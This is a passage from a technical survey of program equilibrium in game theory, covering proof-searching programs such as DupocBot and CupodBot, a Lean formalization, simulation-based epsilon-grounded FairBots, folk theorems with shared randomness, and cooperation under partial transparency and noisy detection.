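A symmetry argument looks more promising but is incomplete. Exchanging C and D in DupocBot's code produces CupodBot. If the programs must therefore take opposite actions, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, because DupocBot is unexploitable. However, the proof system might treat C and D differently. If it represents C by 0 and D by 1, for example, a proof about cooperation might be one character shorter than the corresponding proof about defection. For some k, one program's search could then succeed while the other's fails.

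Duclaux and colleagues close the gap by specifying a proof system, S, that treats the actions alike. S is Peano Arithmetic with two extra constants, c_C and c_D, and the axiom

(c_C = 0 ∧ c_D = 1) ∨ (c_C = 1 ∧ c_D = 0),

where ∨ means "or". One action is 0 and the other is 1, but the axiom leaves open which is which. S also includes the axiom with c_C and c_D exchanged, and the length of a proof is the number of symbols in it. Exchanging the two constants throughout a proof therefore produces another valid proof of exactly the same length.

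The proofs also have to refer to programs, and S refers to them by number. Exchanging c_C and c_D would leave an ordinary numeral for DupocBot's code unchanged, so the new sentence would still be about DupocBot. Duclaux and colleagues therefore refer to programs with expressions that contain these constants. The exchange then turns the expression for DupocBot(k) into the one for CupodBot(k), and vice versa.

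The outcome now follows in three steps:

1. DupocBot(k) searches for a proof that CupodBot(k) cooperates with it, and CupodBot(k) searches for a proof that DupocBot(k) defects against it. Exchanging C and D turns either sentence into the other, so both searches succeed or both fail.
2. If both succeed, DupocBot cooperates and CupodBot defects. If both fail, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.
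3. DupocBot is unexploitable, so both searches fail.

DupocBot therefore defects and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates and gets −1. This outcome holds for every k, whereas the results from the bounded Löb theorem hold only for large k. The proof is specific to S, and other systems that extend Peano Arithmetic may lack the exact symmetry it needs.

The outcomes among five of the programs, for large k, are as follows, with the row program's action first:

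| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | DupocBot | CupodBot | CIMCIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | C, C | C, D | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| **DefectBot** | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| **DupocBot** | C, C | D, D | C, C | D, C | C, C |
| **CupodBot** | C, C | D, D | C, D | D, D | undecided |
| **CIMCIC** | C, C | D, D | C, C | undecided | C, C |

### Checking the proofs by computer

Arguments like these are easy to get wrong, as the DIMCID exercise shows, so Duclaux and colleagues wrote their definitions and proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The code has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas, and took about two months to write. The researchers designed the definitions and the statements to be proved, while AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. Readers don't have to trust the agents' work, because Lean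 rejects invalid proofs. People still need to check that the definitions mean what they should. The results depend on ten of these definitions and on an existing Lean library for logic.

About 96,000 of the lines concern line 3 in the proof of the bounded Löb theorem, which requires S to verify its own proofs at a limited cost. Critch and colleagues assumed that this cost is proportional to a proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound for S, a polynomial of degree 16. This bound is enough because the argument verifies only very short proofs. With g(k) = (log₂ k)², the cost is roughly (log₂ k)^32, which falls below k only when k is above 2^256. Two DupocBots may well cooperate at much smaller limits, since the theorem shows only that some threshold exists.

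### Proving that a search failed

The formalization covers twelve programs, which makes 78 possible matches, including each program against itself. It determines the outcome of 69. The other nine depend on whether one program can prove, within its limit, that another program's search fails.

When DupocBot plays CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, but neither program finds a proof of what the other does. Longer proofs exist, because a proof in S can in principle list every text of at most k symbols and confirm that none is the required proof, but that list is far longer than k symbols.

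When a program's search for a proof of at most k symbols fails, the proof system S cannot always prove in at most k symbols which action the program then takes. AntiBot(k) shows this, assuming S is consistent and can verify what a program outputs. AntiBot(k) searches for a proof in S of at most k symbols that it defects against itself. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. If the search succeeded, AntiBot(k) would cooperate, and S would prove both that it defects and that it cooperates. Since S is consistent, the search fails and AntiBot(k) defects. S cannot prove this in at most k symbols, because the search would have found that proof.

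1. If AntiBot's search succeeded, AntiBot would cooperate, and S would have proved a false sentence. The search therefore fails.
2. AntiBot then defects.
3. By the supposition, S has a proof of at most k symbols that AntiBot defects against itself.
4. This is the proof that AntiBot was searching for, so its search succeeds, which contradicts line 1.

So for at least some failed searches, any proof of the resulting action is longer than the limit.

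This leaves the match between DupocBot(k) and CupodTrollBot(k) undecided. CupodTrollBot defects if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent's code is exactly that of CupodBot(k), and otherwise cooperates. DupocBot has different code, so at every k CupodTrollBot's search fails and it cooperates. DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove in at most k symbols that CupodTrollBot cooperates, which requires proving that a search with the same limit fails. If it can, both programs cooperate; otherwise, DupocBot defects and exploits CupodTrollBot.

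The question is closely related to the consistency of S. Let Con(n) be the sentence that S has no proof of a contradiction in n or fewer symbols. Any proof of a contradiction can be extended in a few steps to prove anything, including that DupocBot and CupodBot have the same code. A proof that CupodTrollBot's search fails therefore also shows that S cannot prove a contradiction in slightly fewer than k symbols. In the precise version by Duclaux and colleagues, if DupocBot finds its proof, then S can prove Con(n) for an n just below k, using at most slightly more than k symbols. Nobody knows whether S has such short proofs of Con(n).

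By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, S can't prove that Con(n) is true for all n, but it can prove Con(n) for each particular n. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) reviews what is known about how long those proofs must be for a broad class of theories. Harvey Friedman proved in 1979 that a theory's shortest proof of its own Con(n) has length at least n^ε, for some ε > 0. For one kind of proof system, a later result raises this lower bound to the order of n/(log n)². A proof of polynomial length always exists, and *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) adds that an algorithm can construct one in polynomial time. These bounds don't determine the outcome of DupocBot's match. If the shortest proofs grow like n², DupocBot defects for large k, but the lower bounds also allow proofs shorter than n.

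The problem is harder when the programs use different axioms. Suppose an opponent searches for proofs in PA+1, and a program that uses PA must prove that the search fails. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (Freund and Pakhomov, 2017) discusses whether a theory has polynomial-length proofs that a stronger theory, strengthened in the way PA+1 strengthens PA, has no short contradictions. Pudlák conjectures that the original theory has no such polynomial-length proofs. Proving this conjecture would also prove that P ≠ NP, which means that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly.

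The same obstacle arises in two other questions from Critch and colleagues. In the match between CupodBot and CIMCIC, both cooperate if CIMCIC finds its proof. If it doesn't, CIMCIC defects, and CupodBot defects only if it can prove that CIMCIC defects. Duclaux and colleagues show that either program could find its proof only if S had similarly short proofs of its own bounded consistency.

Critch and colleagues also asked whether PrudentBot has a bounded version. Duclaux and colleagues define one that cooperates if it can prove, in at most k symbols each, that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against DefectBot. It defects against CooperateBot, as intended. Whether it cooperates with DupocBot or with itself is undecided, because both defect against DefectBot only when a proof search fails. The original PrudentBot avoided this difficulty by using the stronger system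 PA+1 for its second condition. A bounded program might instead use a higher limit for that condition alone, since S has polynomial-length proofs of Con(k).

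## Programs that run each other

A program can find out what its opponent does by running the opponent's code, without proving anything about it. However, if two programs each run the other and copy its action, the chain of runs never ends. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this with the ε-grounded FairBot, which sometimes cooperates without running its opponent. Here ε is a small probability, such as 0.01, and the program has two steps:

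1. With probability ε, cooperate.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program on this program's code and output the same action.

Two ε-grounded FairBots always cooperate with each other. They run each other until one of the runs takes step 1 and cooperates, and every program further up the chain then copies that action. Against DefectBot, an ε-grounded FairBot defects with probability 1 − ε.

### Why the chain ends and cooperation pays

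Each program stops the chain with probability ε, independently of the others. More than n programs run with probability (1 − ε)^n, which approaches zero as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. Exactly n programs run with probability ε(1 − ε)^(n−1), and the average number that run is 1/ε. With ε = 0.01, 100 programs run on average, and more than 500 run less than 1% of the time.

To see whether a player can gain by deviating, suppose player 2 submits the ε-grounded FairBot, and player 1 submits a program that cooperates with it with probability q. Player 2's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. Player 1's expected payoff is three times that probability minus player 1's own, q:

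3(ε + (1 − ε)q) − q = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)q.

If ε is at most 2/3, this payoff is highest at q = 1, where it equals 2. Two ε-grounded FairBots are then a program equilibrium. With ε = 0.01, a player who switches to DefectBot gets 0.03 instead of 2. With ε = 0.9, the player would get 2.7, because the opponent would usually cooperate without checking.

The players don't have to choose the same ε. Any two values up to 2/3 give an equilibrium, and one of them can be zero, since the other program's random choice is enough to end the chain.

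### Strategies borrowed from repeated games

The ε-grounded FairBot resembles tit for tat in a repeated game. Step 1 corresponds to the first round, and step 2 to every later round. Oesterheld generalizes it to the ε-grounded πBot, where π is any rule for replying to an action. With probability ε, the πBot plays a fixed opening. Otherwise, it runs the opponent and applies π to the resulting action.

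The chain is like a repeated game when read from the innermost run outwards. The last program to start plays its opening move, the program that called it replies, and so on up to the action that counts. That action has the same probabilities as the strategy's action in the final round of a repeated game that ends after each round with probability ε. The strategy's weaknesses also carry over. Tit for tat loses the first round to a player who always defects, so the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε.

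In the Prisoner's Dilemma, let a πBot cooperate with probability a after cooperation and b after defection. The opponent does best by always cooperating if

(1 − ε)(a − b) ≥ 1/3.

A fairly forgiving rule can satisfy this condition. A program that always cooperates after cooperation, and half the time after a defection, sustains mutual cooperation when ε is at most 1/3.

But π depends only on the opponent's last action, which rules out many payoffs in Tennenholtz's folk theorem. For example, it rules out the split of 2.5 and 0.5, in which player 1 cooperates half the time and player 2 always cooperates. Player 1's program sometimes cooperates and sometimes defects when player 2's program runs it, so player 2's program must cooperate in response to either action. Player 1 could then defect every time and get 3. Player 2's program cannot distinguish a planned defection from an unplanned one,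 because that would require keeping track of earlier rounds.

### Three or more players

With three players, a program would naturally run both of its opponents. Each run then starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, which is more than one whenever ε is below 1/2. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, calculate how often such a process ends. Let h_t be the probability that it ends within t levels of runs. Then h_0 = ε and

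h_t = ε + (1 − ε)h_{t−1}²,

because either the program stops at once or both of the runs it starts must finish. For ε below 1/2, this approaches ε/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.01, the programs produce an action only about 1% of the time.

Sometimes it is enough to run one opponent at random. Suppose each of three players can give 1 to everyone, themselves included, or keep 2. Each program cooperates with probability ε and otherwise copies a randomly chosen opponent. If player 1 defects with probability q, each of the others defects with a probability p that satisfies

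p = ((1 − ε)/2)(q + p), so p = q(1 − ε)/(1 + ε).

Player 1 gains 1 by defecting and loses 1 for each other player who defects. The deviation is unprofitable as long as ε is at most 1/3.

This works because defecting punishes everybody, so nobody needs to know who defected first. Cooper and colleagues give a game where it matters who defected first. Players 2 and 3 can each give 3 to each of the three players or keep 8. Player 1 can do nothing, move 3 from player 2 to player 3, or move 3 from player 3 to player 2. If players 2 and 3 both give and player 1 does nothing, everyone gets 6.

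A player who keeps the 8 gains 5. To outweigh that gain, the other giver must stop giving, so that the defector loses 3, and player 1 must take another 3 from the defector. But if player 1's program runs only player 3's program and finds that it defects, player 3 may have been punishing player 2 for defecting. Taking 3 from player 3 would then reward player 2, the original defector. Cooper and colleagues show that this problem remains whatever probabilities the programs use to choose which other program to run.

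### Passing on the random numbers

The solution is to make all the runs stop together. Cooper and colleagues treat a program's random choices as part of its input, represented by an endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1. The program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it plays its opening action. Otherwise, it runs all the programs, including itself, on the same list with one or more numbers removed from the front.

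Suppose ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. The program then works out three rounds:

| Round | List the programs receive | Numbers before the first below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04, … | 0 |
| 2 | 0.35, 0.04, … | 1 |
| 3 (real) | 0.62, 0.35, 0.04, … | 2 |

In round 1, every program plays its opening action. In round 2, each can respond to round 1, and in round 3, each can respond to both earlier rounds. A program doesn't receive the numbers that its caller removed, so it can't tell whether its round is the real one. Similarly, a player in a repeated game that may end after any round can't tell which round is the last.

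Every run receives a shorter list than the program that started it, so the process ends with probability 1. It may still take a very long time, because each round's runs repeat all the earlier ones, and the number of runs at least doubles with each extra round. If at least two programs use an ε below 1/2, the average running time is infinite. Storing and reusing results avoids this. With three players and ε = 0.01, this leaves only about 300 different runs on average.

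These programs can follow any repeated-game strategy that a computer can carry out, such as grim trigger, which cooperates until someone defects and then punishes forever.

### A folk theorem with shared randomness

If all the programs receive the same list, they also agree on which round is real. Cooper and colleagues prove that the players can then reach any payoffs that give each of them more than their minimax value, including payoffs that require correlated play. This result requires all the programs to use the same, sufficiently small ε.

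The game in which two players fight or relinquish shows why sharing the list matters. Player 1 fights in odd rounds and relinquishes in even ones, while player 2 does the reverse. Both programs are always in the same round, so exactly one player fights each time. With ε = 0.01, each player gets about 5 on average, instead of the 3.125 possible without correlation. If one player deviates, the other fights from then on, so the deviator gets at most 2 in every later round.

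Programs may also have private random numbers, which makes deviations harder to judge. The theorem's construction therefore shows a special symbol in place of any simulated action for which a program read its private numbers. The other programs can treat this symbol as a deviation and punish it.

Cooper and colleagues analyze a game between three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If some defect and the rest cooperate, the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each and everyone else gets nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. Two lawyers enforce an equal split, which leaves everyone with 9 after fees, but a single lawyer can't stop a defector.

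With a shared list, the pirates can sustain full cooperation by hiring lawyers as soon as anyone has deviated. A pirate who first defects in the real round gains 4. One who first defects in an earlier, simulated round loses 1, because the others respond with lawyers. Whichever round the pirate picks, the game ends there with probability ε and continues with probability 1 − ε. Defecting therefore doesn't pay if

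4ε ≤ 1 − ε,

or ε ≤ 1/5.

The theorem requires more coordination than the original ε-grounded FairBot does. In Filan's interview, Oesterheld says that programs with different values of ε still halt but no longer match a repeated game exactly.

The players also need a shared source of random numbers. They could make one by each putting a random seed in their program and combining the seeds, much as Kalai and colleagues' players attach random numbers to their devices. But a finite seed produces only finitely many lists, so some round must be the last possible one. A program that detects that round can safely defect, because it isn't in a simulation. Cooper and colleagues expect this to be hard to exploit when the seeds are long, but they leave the details open.

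### Private randomness

Without a shared list of random numbers, each program has to run the others on its own. In one program's simulation, player 1 may defect and the other two punish it together, while in another's everyone cooperates. The real actions then don't match either simulation.

Pirate 1 can exploit this with a program that defects with probability 3/4, depending on the number that follows the first one below ε. That number is the same in every round of a given simulation, so the simulated pirate 1 either defects in every round or never does, and simulating more rounds doesn't help. Pirates 2 and 3 each see a defection with probability at most 3/4, independently of each other and of what pirate 1 really does.

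Suppose they respond with lawyers. Both do so with probability 9/16, and pirate 1 gets 9. Otherwise, pirate 1 gets 14 or 10, which averages 13. The total is

(9/16) × 9 + (7/16) × 13 = 10.75.

If they respond by defecting, pirate 1 still gets about 10.66. Both are better than 10, so full cooperation isn't an equilibrium for these programs.

Cooper and colleagues turn this reasoning into a general test. Suppose the players intend to use mixed strategies s_1, …, s_n, and player i replaces s_i with another strategy d with probability q. The others can detect this with probability at most q each. Let R_j(d) be player j's average response to the actions that d produces. Player i then gets

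u_i((1 − q)s_i + qd, (1 − q)s_j + qR_j(d) for every other player j).

An equilibrium requires responses that keep this from exceeding player i's intended payoff, whatever q and d are. If the deviator also loses at least some fixed multiple of q, programs of this type can reach the intended payoffs. They play definite actions in a fixed order, with the right frequencies, so that any departure from the order is visible.

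The folk theorem still holds for one class of games. A game is additively separable if each player's payoff is a sum of parts that each depend on only one player's action. Correlation between the players' actions then doesn't affect expected payoffs. In such games, private random numbers are enough to sustain in equilibrium all payoffs that the players can produce independently and that exceed their minimax values. The game in which players give or keep money belongs to this class, and cooperation in it is an equilibrium if ε is below 1/6.

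This Prisoner's Dilemma does too, so the new programs can reach the split of 2.5 and 0.5. Player 1's program alternates between cooperation and defection on a schedule that gives the right average. Player 2's program can check whether each defection was on schedule.

### What no program that only simulates can do

Other simulating programs can do better in some games. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a trust game in which player 1 has $3 and may keep it or send it to player 2, which doubles it. Player 2 is then either fair and returns $4, or greedy and keeps everything:

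| | Fair | Greedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep** | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| **Send** | 4, 2 | 0, 6 |

If player 1 detects greed only as often as it occurs, player 2 can be greedy with probability q and get

(1 − q)(2 + 4q),

which is 2.25 at q = 1/4. But suppose player 2 submits a program that is always fair, and player 1's program runs it twice with independent random numbers, sending the money only if both runs are fair. A greedy deviation then gives player 2

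(1 − q)²(2 + 4q) = 2 − 6q² + 4q³,

which is never more than 2. Two runs are safe here because player 2's program doesn't run anything itself.

To find the limits of the approach, Cooper and colleagues define simulationist programs, which use the other programs only by running them, either on each other or on programs that are themselves simulationist. Without that last condition, a program could run its opponent against one that compares source code, and learn about the opponent's text from the result. A simulationist program can do any number of runs and decide when to stop in any way, but it can't punish a deviation by running forever.

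Even these programs can't sustain full cooperation among the pirates without shared randomness. For each pirate's program, let T be the number of levels of runs it goes through, which depends on its random numbers. A pirate can submit a program that defects only when T is at least some number t. Another program detects this only if its own T is at least t + 1, since a program's runs always have fewer levels than the program itself. The proof then leads to a contradiction:

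1. Let t be the largest number for which pirate 1's T is at least t with probability 3/4 or more. Suppose pirate 1 defects in exactly those cases.
2. Punishing by defection doesn't work, since pirate 1 gets at least (3/4) × 14 = 10.5. The others must use lawyers, and both must detect the defection.
3. Let p be the probability that pirate 1 defects and d the probability that pirate 2 detects it. Even if pirate 3 always detects it, deterring pirate 1 requires 4p(1 − d) ≤ d. As p is at least 3/4, so is d.
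4. Pirate 2's T is therefore at least t + 1 with probability 3/4 or more. Now suppose pirate 2 defects in those cases. By the same argument, pirate 1's T must be at least t + 2 with probability 3/4 or more.
5. This contradicts the choice of t as the largest such number.

Tennenholtz's folk theorem covers full cooperation here, because each pirate gets 10, which is more than its minimax value of at most 9. Programs that compare source code can therefore cooperate fully in this game, while simulationist programs can't. With two players, it is not known whether simulationist programs can reach every outcome that passes a similar test.

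### Do robust programs cooperate with each other?

The ε-grounded FairBot and the programs that search for proofs were both meant to avoid CliqueBot's dependence on exact text. This robustness has no agreed formal definition, but one natural test is whether players who choose different robust programs still cooperate. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Oesterheld (2022) finds that they do, with one adjustment. The results cover versions of FairBot, PrudentBot and CIMCIC that have no limit on proof length.

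FairBot and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperate with each other. Let A be the sentence that FairBot cooperates, and B the sentence that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates whatever its random numbers. By definition, FairBot cooperates if PA proves B, so □B implies A. A implies B because the ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates at once or copies FairBot. PA can prove both implications, so it proves □B → B, and by Löb's theorem it proves B. FairBot finds that proof and cooperates, and the ε-grounded FairBot does too.

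CIMCIC doesn't even need Löb's theorem in this match, because the conditional it has to prove follows directly from the ε-grounded FairBot's code.

PrudentBot is the exception because it requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. PrudentBot therefore defects, and the ε-grounded FairBot copies that defection with probability 1 − ε. The adjusted PrudentBot requires only a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If θ is at most 1 − ε, both cooperate. PrudentBot's programmer must therefore set θ low enough for the largest ε an opponent is likely to use.

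With ε at most 2/3 and this adjustment, any two of the four programs cooperate and form an equilibrium. CliqueBot cooperates with none of them. The result covers only mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the programs all aim at the same outcome. It doesn't help players whose programs aim at different divisions of the payoffs.

### Paying to simulate and simulating together

The endless chain doesn't arise if only one player can simulate the other. In *Game theory with simulation of other players* (2023), Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer let one player give up some payoff to learn the other's action and then play the best response. Simulation of this kind can't produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the best response is always to defect, but it can help in the trust game.

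Without simulation, player 1 keeps the money in every equilibrium, and the players get 3 and 0. If player 1 can pay c to simulate player 2 and see whether it will be fair, and c is at most 3/4, there is an equilibrium in which player 2 is fair with probability 1 − c/3. Player 1 simulates with probability 2/3 and otherwise sends the money without simulating. Player 2 gets 2 for being fair and an average of (1/3) × 6 = 2 for being greedy. Player 1 gets an average of 4 − 4c/3 whether or not it simulates, which is 3.6 if c is 0.3.

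Player 2 must sometimes be greedy in this equilibrium, because player 1 wouldn't pay to check a player who was always fair. The old outcome also remains an equilibrium, since checking is a waste of money if player 2 is always greedy.

In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) consider a device that simulates both players together and shows them the result before they act. A single simulation doesn't lead to cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Players who have seen the result know they are in the real game, where nobody can respond to their actions, so they defect.

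In the recursive version, the simulated players also watch a simulation, and so on. With some probability p, such as 1%, the device at each level does not start another simulation. A player who has seen k nested simulations may be in the real game or in a simulation that others are watching. Only actions in the real game affect anyone's payoff.

This game is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated one. The real players see exactly k simulations with probability p(1 − p)^k, so a player's expected payoff is

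p Σ_{k≥0} (1 − p)^k u_i(actions after k simulations).

This is the average payoff in a repeated game where each round counts 1 − p times as much as the one before, so the folk theorems apply directly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects against a grim trigger gains 1 in one round and loses 2 in every later round. Cooperation is an equilibrium if p ≤ 2(1 − p), which means p ≤ 2/3, the same limit as for the ε-grounded FairBot.

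Unfair arrangements can be equilibria too. One player can demand to defect while the other cooperates whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten, and threaten to defect permanently if the other refuses. Cooperation also requires that there be no known last level of simulation. If the device can run only a fixed number of nested simulations, the game is equivalent to a finitely repeated one, and in a finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma both players always defect.

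Kovarik and colleagues treat the simulated agents as rational players, while in a program game the players are the people who submit the programs. Cooper and colleagues describe their programs with shared randomness very roughly as a way to get the same effect without a central device.

### Simulation compared with proof

The ε-grounded FairBot takes only a few lines of code, while the bounded versions of FairBot need a proof search. The simpler program may run longer when it cooperates, a weakness that *A failed solution to open-source game theory* also points out. Two ε-grounded FairBots are certain to cooperate, but they call each other 1/ε times on average before they do, whereas two DupocBots can finish quickly if they try the right proof first.

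Oesterheld suggests in Filan's interview that a compiler could recognize common cases and skip the repeated calls. It could draw the length of the chain of calls at random, or detect that every program in the chain will copy C. This would be a limited form of proof that doesn't require a general search.

The comparison reverses when the opponent defects. The ε-grounded FairBot usually just runs DefectBot once and copies the result, while DupocBot has to finish its whole search.

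Simulation also works on opponents that are too complicated to analyse. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a large neural network. It may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the network's output, but a program can still run it. DupocBot would defect against the network because it could not find a proof.

However, the ε-grounded FairBot is not fully protected from exploitation. Against DefectBot it loses ε on average, while FairBot and DupocBot lose nothing. A smaller ε reduces this loss but lengthens the chain of calls when two such programs meet. Reducing the average loss to 0.001, for instance, takes an average of 1,000 calls, which could require a lot of compute if each call runs a large neural network.

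Like FairBot, the ε-grounded FairBot fails to exploit CooperateBot. Oesterheld considers this hard to fix in a principled way. In a repeated game, a player can defect once to see whether the opponent reacts. A program in a one-shot game acts only once, so testing how the opponent would react to a different action requires simulating the opponent against a changed program. The opponent may then respond to the change in the code as well as to the defection. A programmer can add checks for particular kinds of CooperateBot, such as programs that never read their input, but these checks catch only the kinds the programmer thought of.

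## Programs that hold probabilities over which program they face

Programs that compare, analyse or run the opponent's code need access to that code. In Duclaux and colleagues' model of partial transparency, programs receive only a belief about which program they face. The question is how informative that belief must be for cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma to be an equilibrium.

### Programs, beliefs and transparency maps

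The model has a base game and a finite set Σ of admissible programs, which both players know. For every action, Σ includes a program that always plays it. Given any belief μ as input, every program p halts and plays an action, written p(μ).

Two transparency maps, τ_1 and τ_2, determine the inputs. If the players submit p1 and p2, player 1's program receives the belief τ_1(p2) and player 2's program receives τ_2(p1). Player i's payoff is then

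u_i(p1(τ_1(p2)), p2(τ_2(p1))).

The pair is an equilibrium if neither player gains by switching programs. For player 1 the condition is that, for every q in Σ,

u_1(p1(τ_1(p2)), p2(τ_2(p1))) ≥ u_1(q(τ_1(p2)), p2(τ_2(q))).

Switching from p1 to q doesn't affect player 1's belief, which depends only on player 2's program. It can affect player 2's action only by changing player 2's belief from τ_2(p1) to τ_2(q).

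The definition doesn't require beliefs to be accurate, so a transparency map may give probability 0 to the program the opponent submitted. Reflective oracles, by contrast, produce beliefs consistent with what the programs do, and players who meet repeatedly can correct their beliefs.

Maps that always give probability 1 to the submitted program recover full transparency, and constant maps recover the base game.

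Some equilibria exist under every pair of maps. Two programs that ignore their input form an equilibrium exactly when their actions are a Nash equilibrium of the base game. Because Σ is finite, Nash's theorem also guarantees an equilibrium in which players may choose their programs at random.

### Changes the opponent can't observe

A program's belief about its opponent can be informative but useless for cooperation. Suppose two companies, A and B, each sell three programs. One always cooperates, one always defects, and one cooperates only if the opposing program comes from the same company. A program's belief specifies only which company made the opposing program.

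If both players submit A's third program, both programs cooperate, much like two CliqueBots. But if player 1 switches to A's DefectBot, player 2's program receives the same belief as before and still cooperates, so player 1 gets 3 instead of 2.

Duclaux and colleagues call such switches undetectable deviations. Player 1 has them if, for every program p in Σ, every belief μ that player 1's program could receive, and every action x, there is a program r such that

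- τ_2(r) = τ_2(p), so player 2's program can't distinguish r from p, and
- r(μ) = x.

If both players have undetectable deviations, the equilibria in which neither player randomizes lead to exactly the same outcomes as those of the base game. The proof is short:

1. Let p1 and p2 be an equilibrium in which the players take actions a_1 and a_2. Let μ = τ_1(p2), and let x be player 1's best response to a_2.
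2. By assumption, there is a program r with τ_2(r) = τ_2(p1) and r(μ) = x.
3. If player 1 switches to r, player 2's program receives the same belief and still plays a_2, while player 1 now plays x.
4. Since p1 and p2 are an equilibrium, this switch can't raise player 1's payoff. So a_1 is already a best response to a_2.
5. The same argument applies to player 2, so a_1 and a_2 are a Nash equilibrium of the base game.
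6. Conversely, programs that always play the actions of a base-game equilibrium are an equilibrium under any transparency maps.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players defect in every such equilibrium if at least one of them has undetectable deviations. By steps 1 to 4, that player defects. The other player must then defect too, because cooperating with a defector yields −1, while submitting DefectBot guarantees at least 0.

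Undetectable deviations require several programs to produce the same belief. Each belief that player 2's program can receive must come from at least one program per action, so the number of beliefs times the number of actions can't exceed the number of programs. Under full transparency, every program produces a different belief, so no player has undetectable deviations when there are two or more actions.

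Testing a program without reading its code has the same weakness. If player 2 sees only how player 1's program responds to test inputs, player 1 can submit a program that passes the tests and defects on every other input. Tests can deter this only if the program can't distinguish them from the real game.

### TauDupocBot

TauDupocBot(k, α) is a version of DupocBot that has beliefs about which program it faces. For each program to which it assigns a positive probability, it searches for a proof of at most k symbols that the program would cooperate if certain of facing TauDupocBot(k, α). It adds up the probabilities of the programs for which it finds a proof and cooperates if the total is at least α. The threshold α, a number between 0 and 1, measures how cautious TauDupocBot is.

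Suppose the belief gives probability 0.6 to programs that provably would cooperate and 0.4 to DefectBot. TauDupocBot then cooperates if α is 0.5 and defects if α is 0.8. Unlike DupocBot, it can be exploited. If the opponent turns out to be DefectBot, the version with α = 0.5 cooperates and gets −1.

The belief alone gives no reason to cooperate. With the opponent's action held fixed, the expected payoffs are

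- 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.8 for cooperating, and
- 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.8 for defecting.

Defecting earns 1 more against either action, so it earns 1 more under any belief about the opponent. Cooperating is worthwhile only if submitting a cooperative program makes the opponent's belief more favorable.

For example, let player 2 submit TauDupocBot. If player 1 submits TauDupocBot too, player 2's belief gives 0.6 to programs that would cooperate. If player 1 submits DefectBot, it gives them only 0.3. Assuming that player 1's TauDupocBot cooperates, player 1's payoffs depend on player 2's caution:

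| Player 2's caution | Player 1 submits TauDupocBot | Player 1 submits DefectBot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −1 | 0 |

Player 2's program cooperates with both programs at a caution of 0.2 and with neither at 0.8. Player 1 has a reason to cooperate only if player 2's caution is above 0.3 and at most 0.6.

### How likely detection must be

In this model, switching programs either changes the opponent's belief or doesn't. In other models, the opponent detects a switch with some probability. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) describes two firms that each decide whether to sue the other. Each must discuss its decision with its board, and the discussion may leak.

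Suppose a player in Tennenholtz's Prisoner's Dilemma believes that a plan to defect would leak with probability ε, and that the opponent would then defect too. Defecting yields 3(1 − ε) on average and cooperating yields 2, so cooperating is better if ε is above 1/3. This holds even if neither player reads any code and the belief about the leak is wrong. Standard game theory is the special case in which a player's beliefs about the others don't change when the player switches strategies, as *Translucent Players* (2016) puts it.

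If players may hold any expectations of this kind, rationality rules out very few strategies. Halpern and Pass assume that all players are rational, that they all believe the others would remain rational even if they themselves switched, and so on. These assumptions exclude a strategy only if its best payoff is lower than another strategy's worst payoff. One then repeats the test on the remaining strategies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the worst payoff from defecting is 0 and the best from cooperating is 2, so both actions survive.

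Detection can also produce false alarms. Block and Levine (2015), in *Codes of Conduct, Private Information and Repeated Games*, let players commit to codes of conduct and then receive a noisy signal of whether their codes match. Let p be the probability of an alarm when the codes match and q the probability when they differ, with separate signals for the two players. Consider the code "cooperate unless there is an alarm". If both players adopt it in Tennenholtz's game, each cooperates with probability 1 − p and expects 2(1 − p). A player who always defects expects 3(1 − q). The code is therefore an equilibrium if

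q ≥ 1/3 + 2p/3.

The corresponding condition for the payoffs in Block and Levine is q ≥ 1/5 + 4p/5. Without false alarms, the two conditions become q ≥ 1/3 and q ≥ 1/5.

A weaker signal is enough if the game lasts longer. In the version with T rounds and no false alarms, a player who hears no alarm cooperates until the other defects. The most tempting deviation is to defect only in the last round, which gains 1, but if an alarm sounds at the start, the opponent defects throughout. For two or more rounds, cooperation is an equilibrium if q is at least 1/(4T + 2), which is about 2.4% for ten rounds.

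With more than two players, not everyone needs to receive a signal about everyone else. In *A folk theorem with codes of conduct and communication*, Block and Levine (2016) let players publicly announce what they have detected, and it is enough if at least two others observe each player. With only one observer, a deviator could accuse that observer, and the remaining players wouldn't know whom to punish.

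### Beliefs about beliefs

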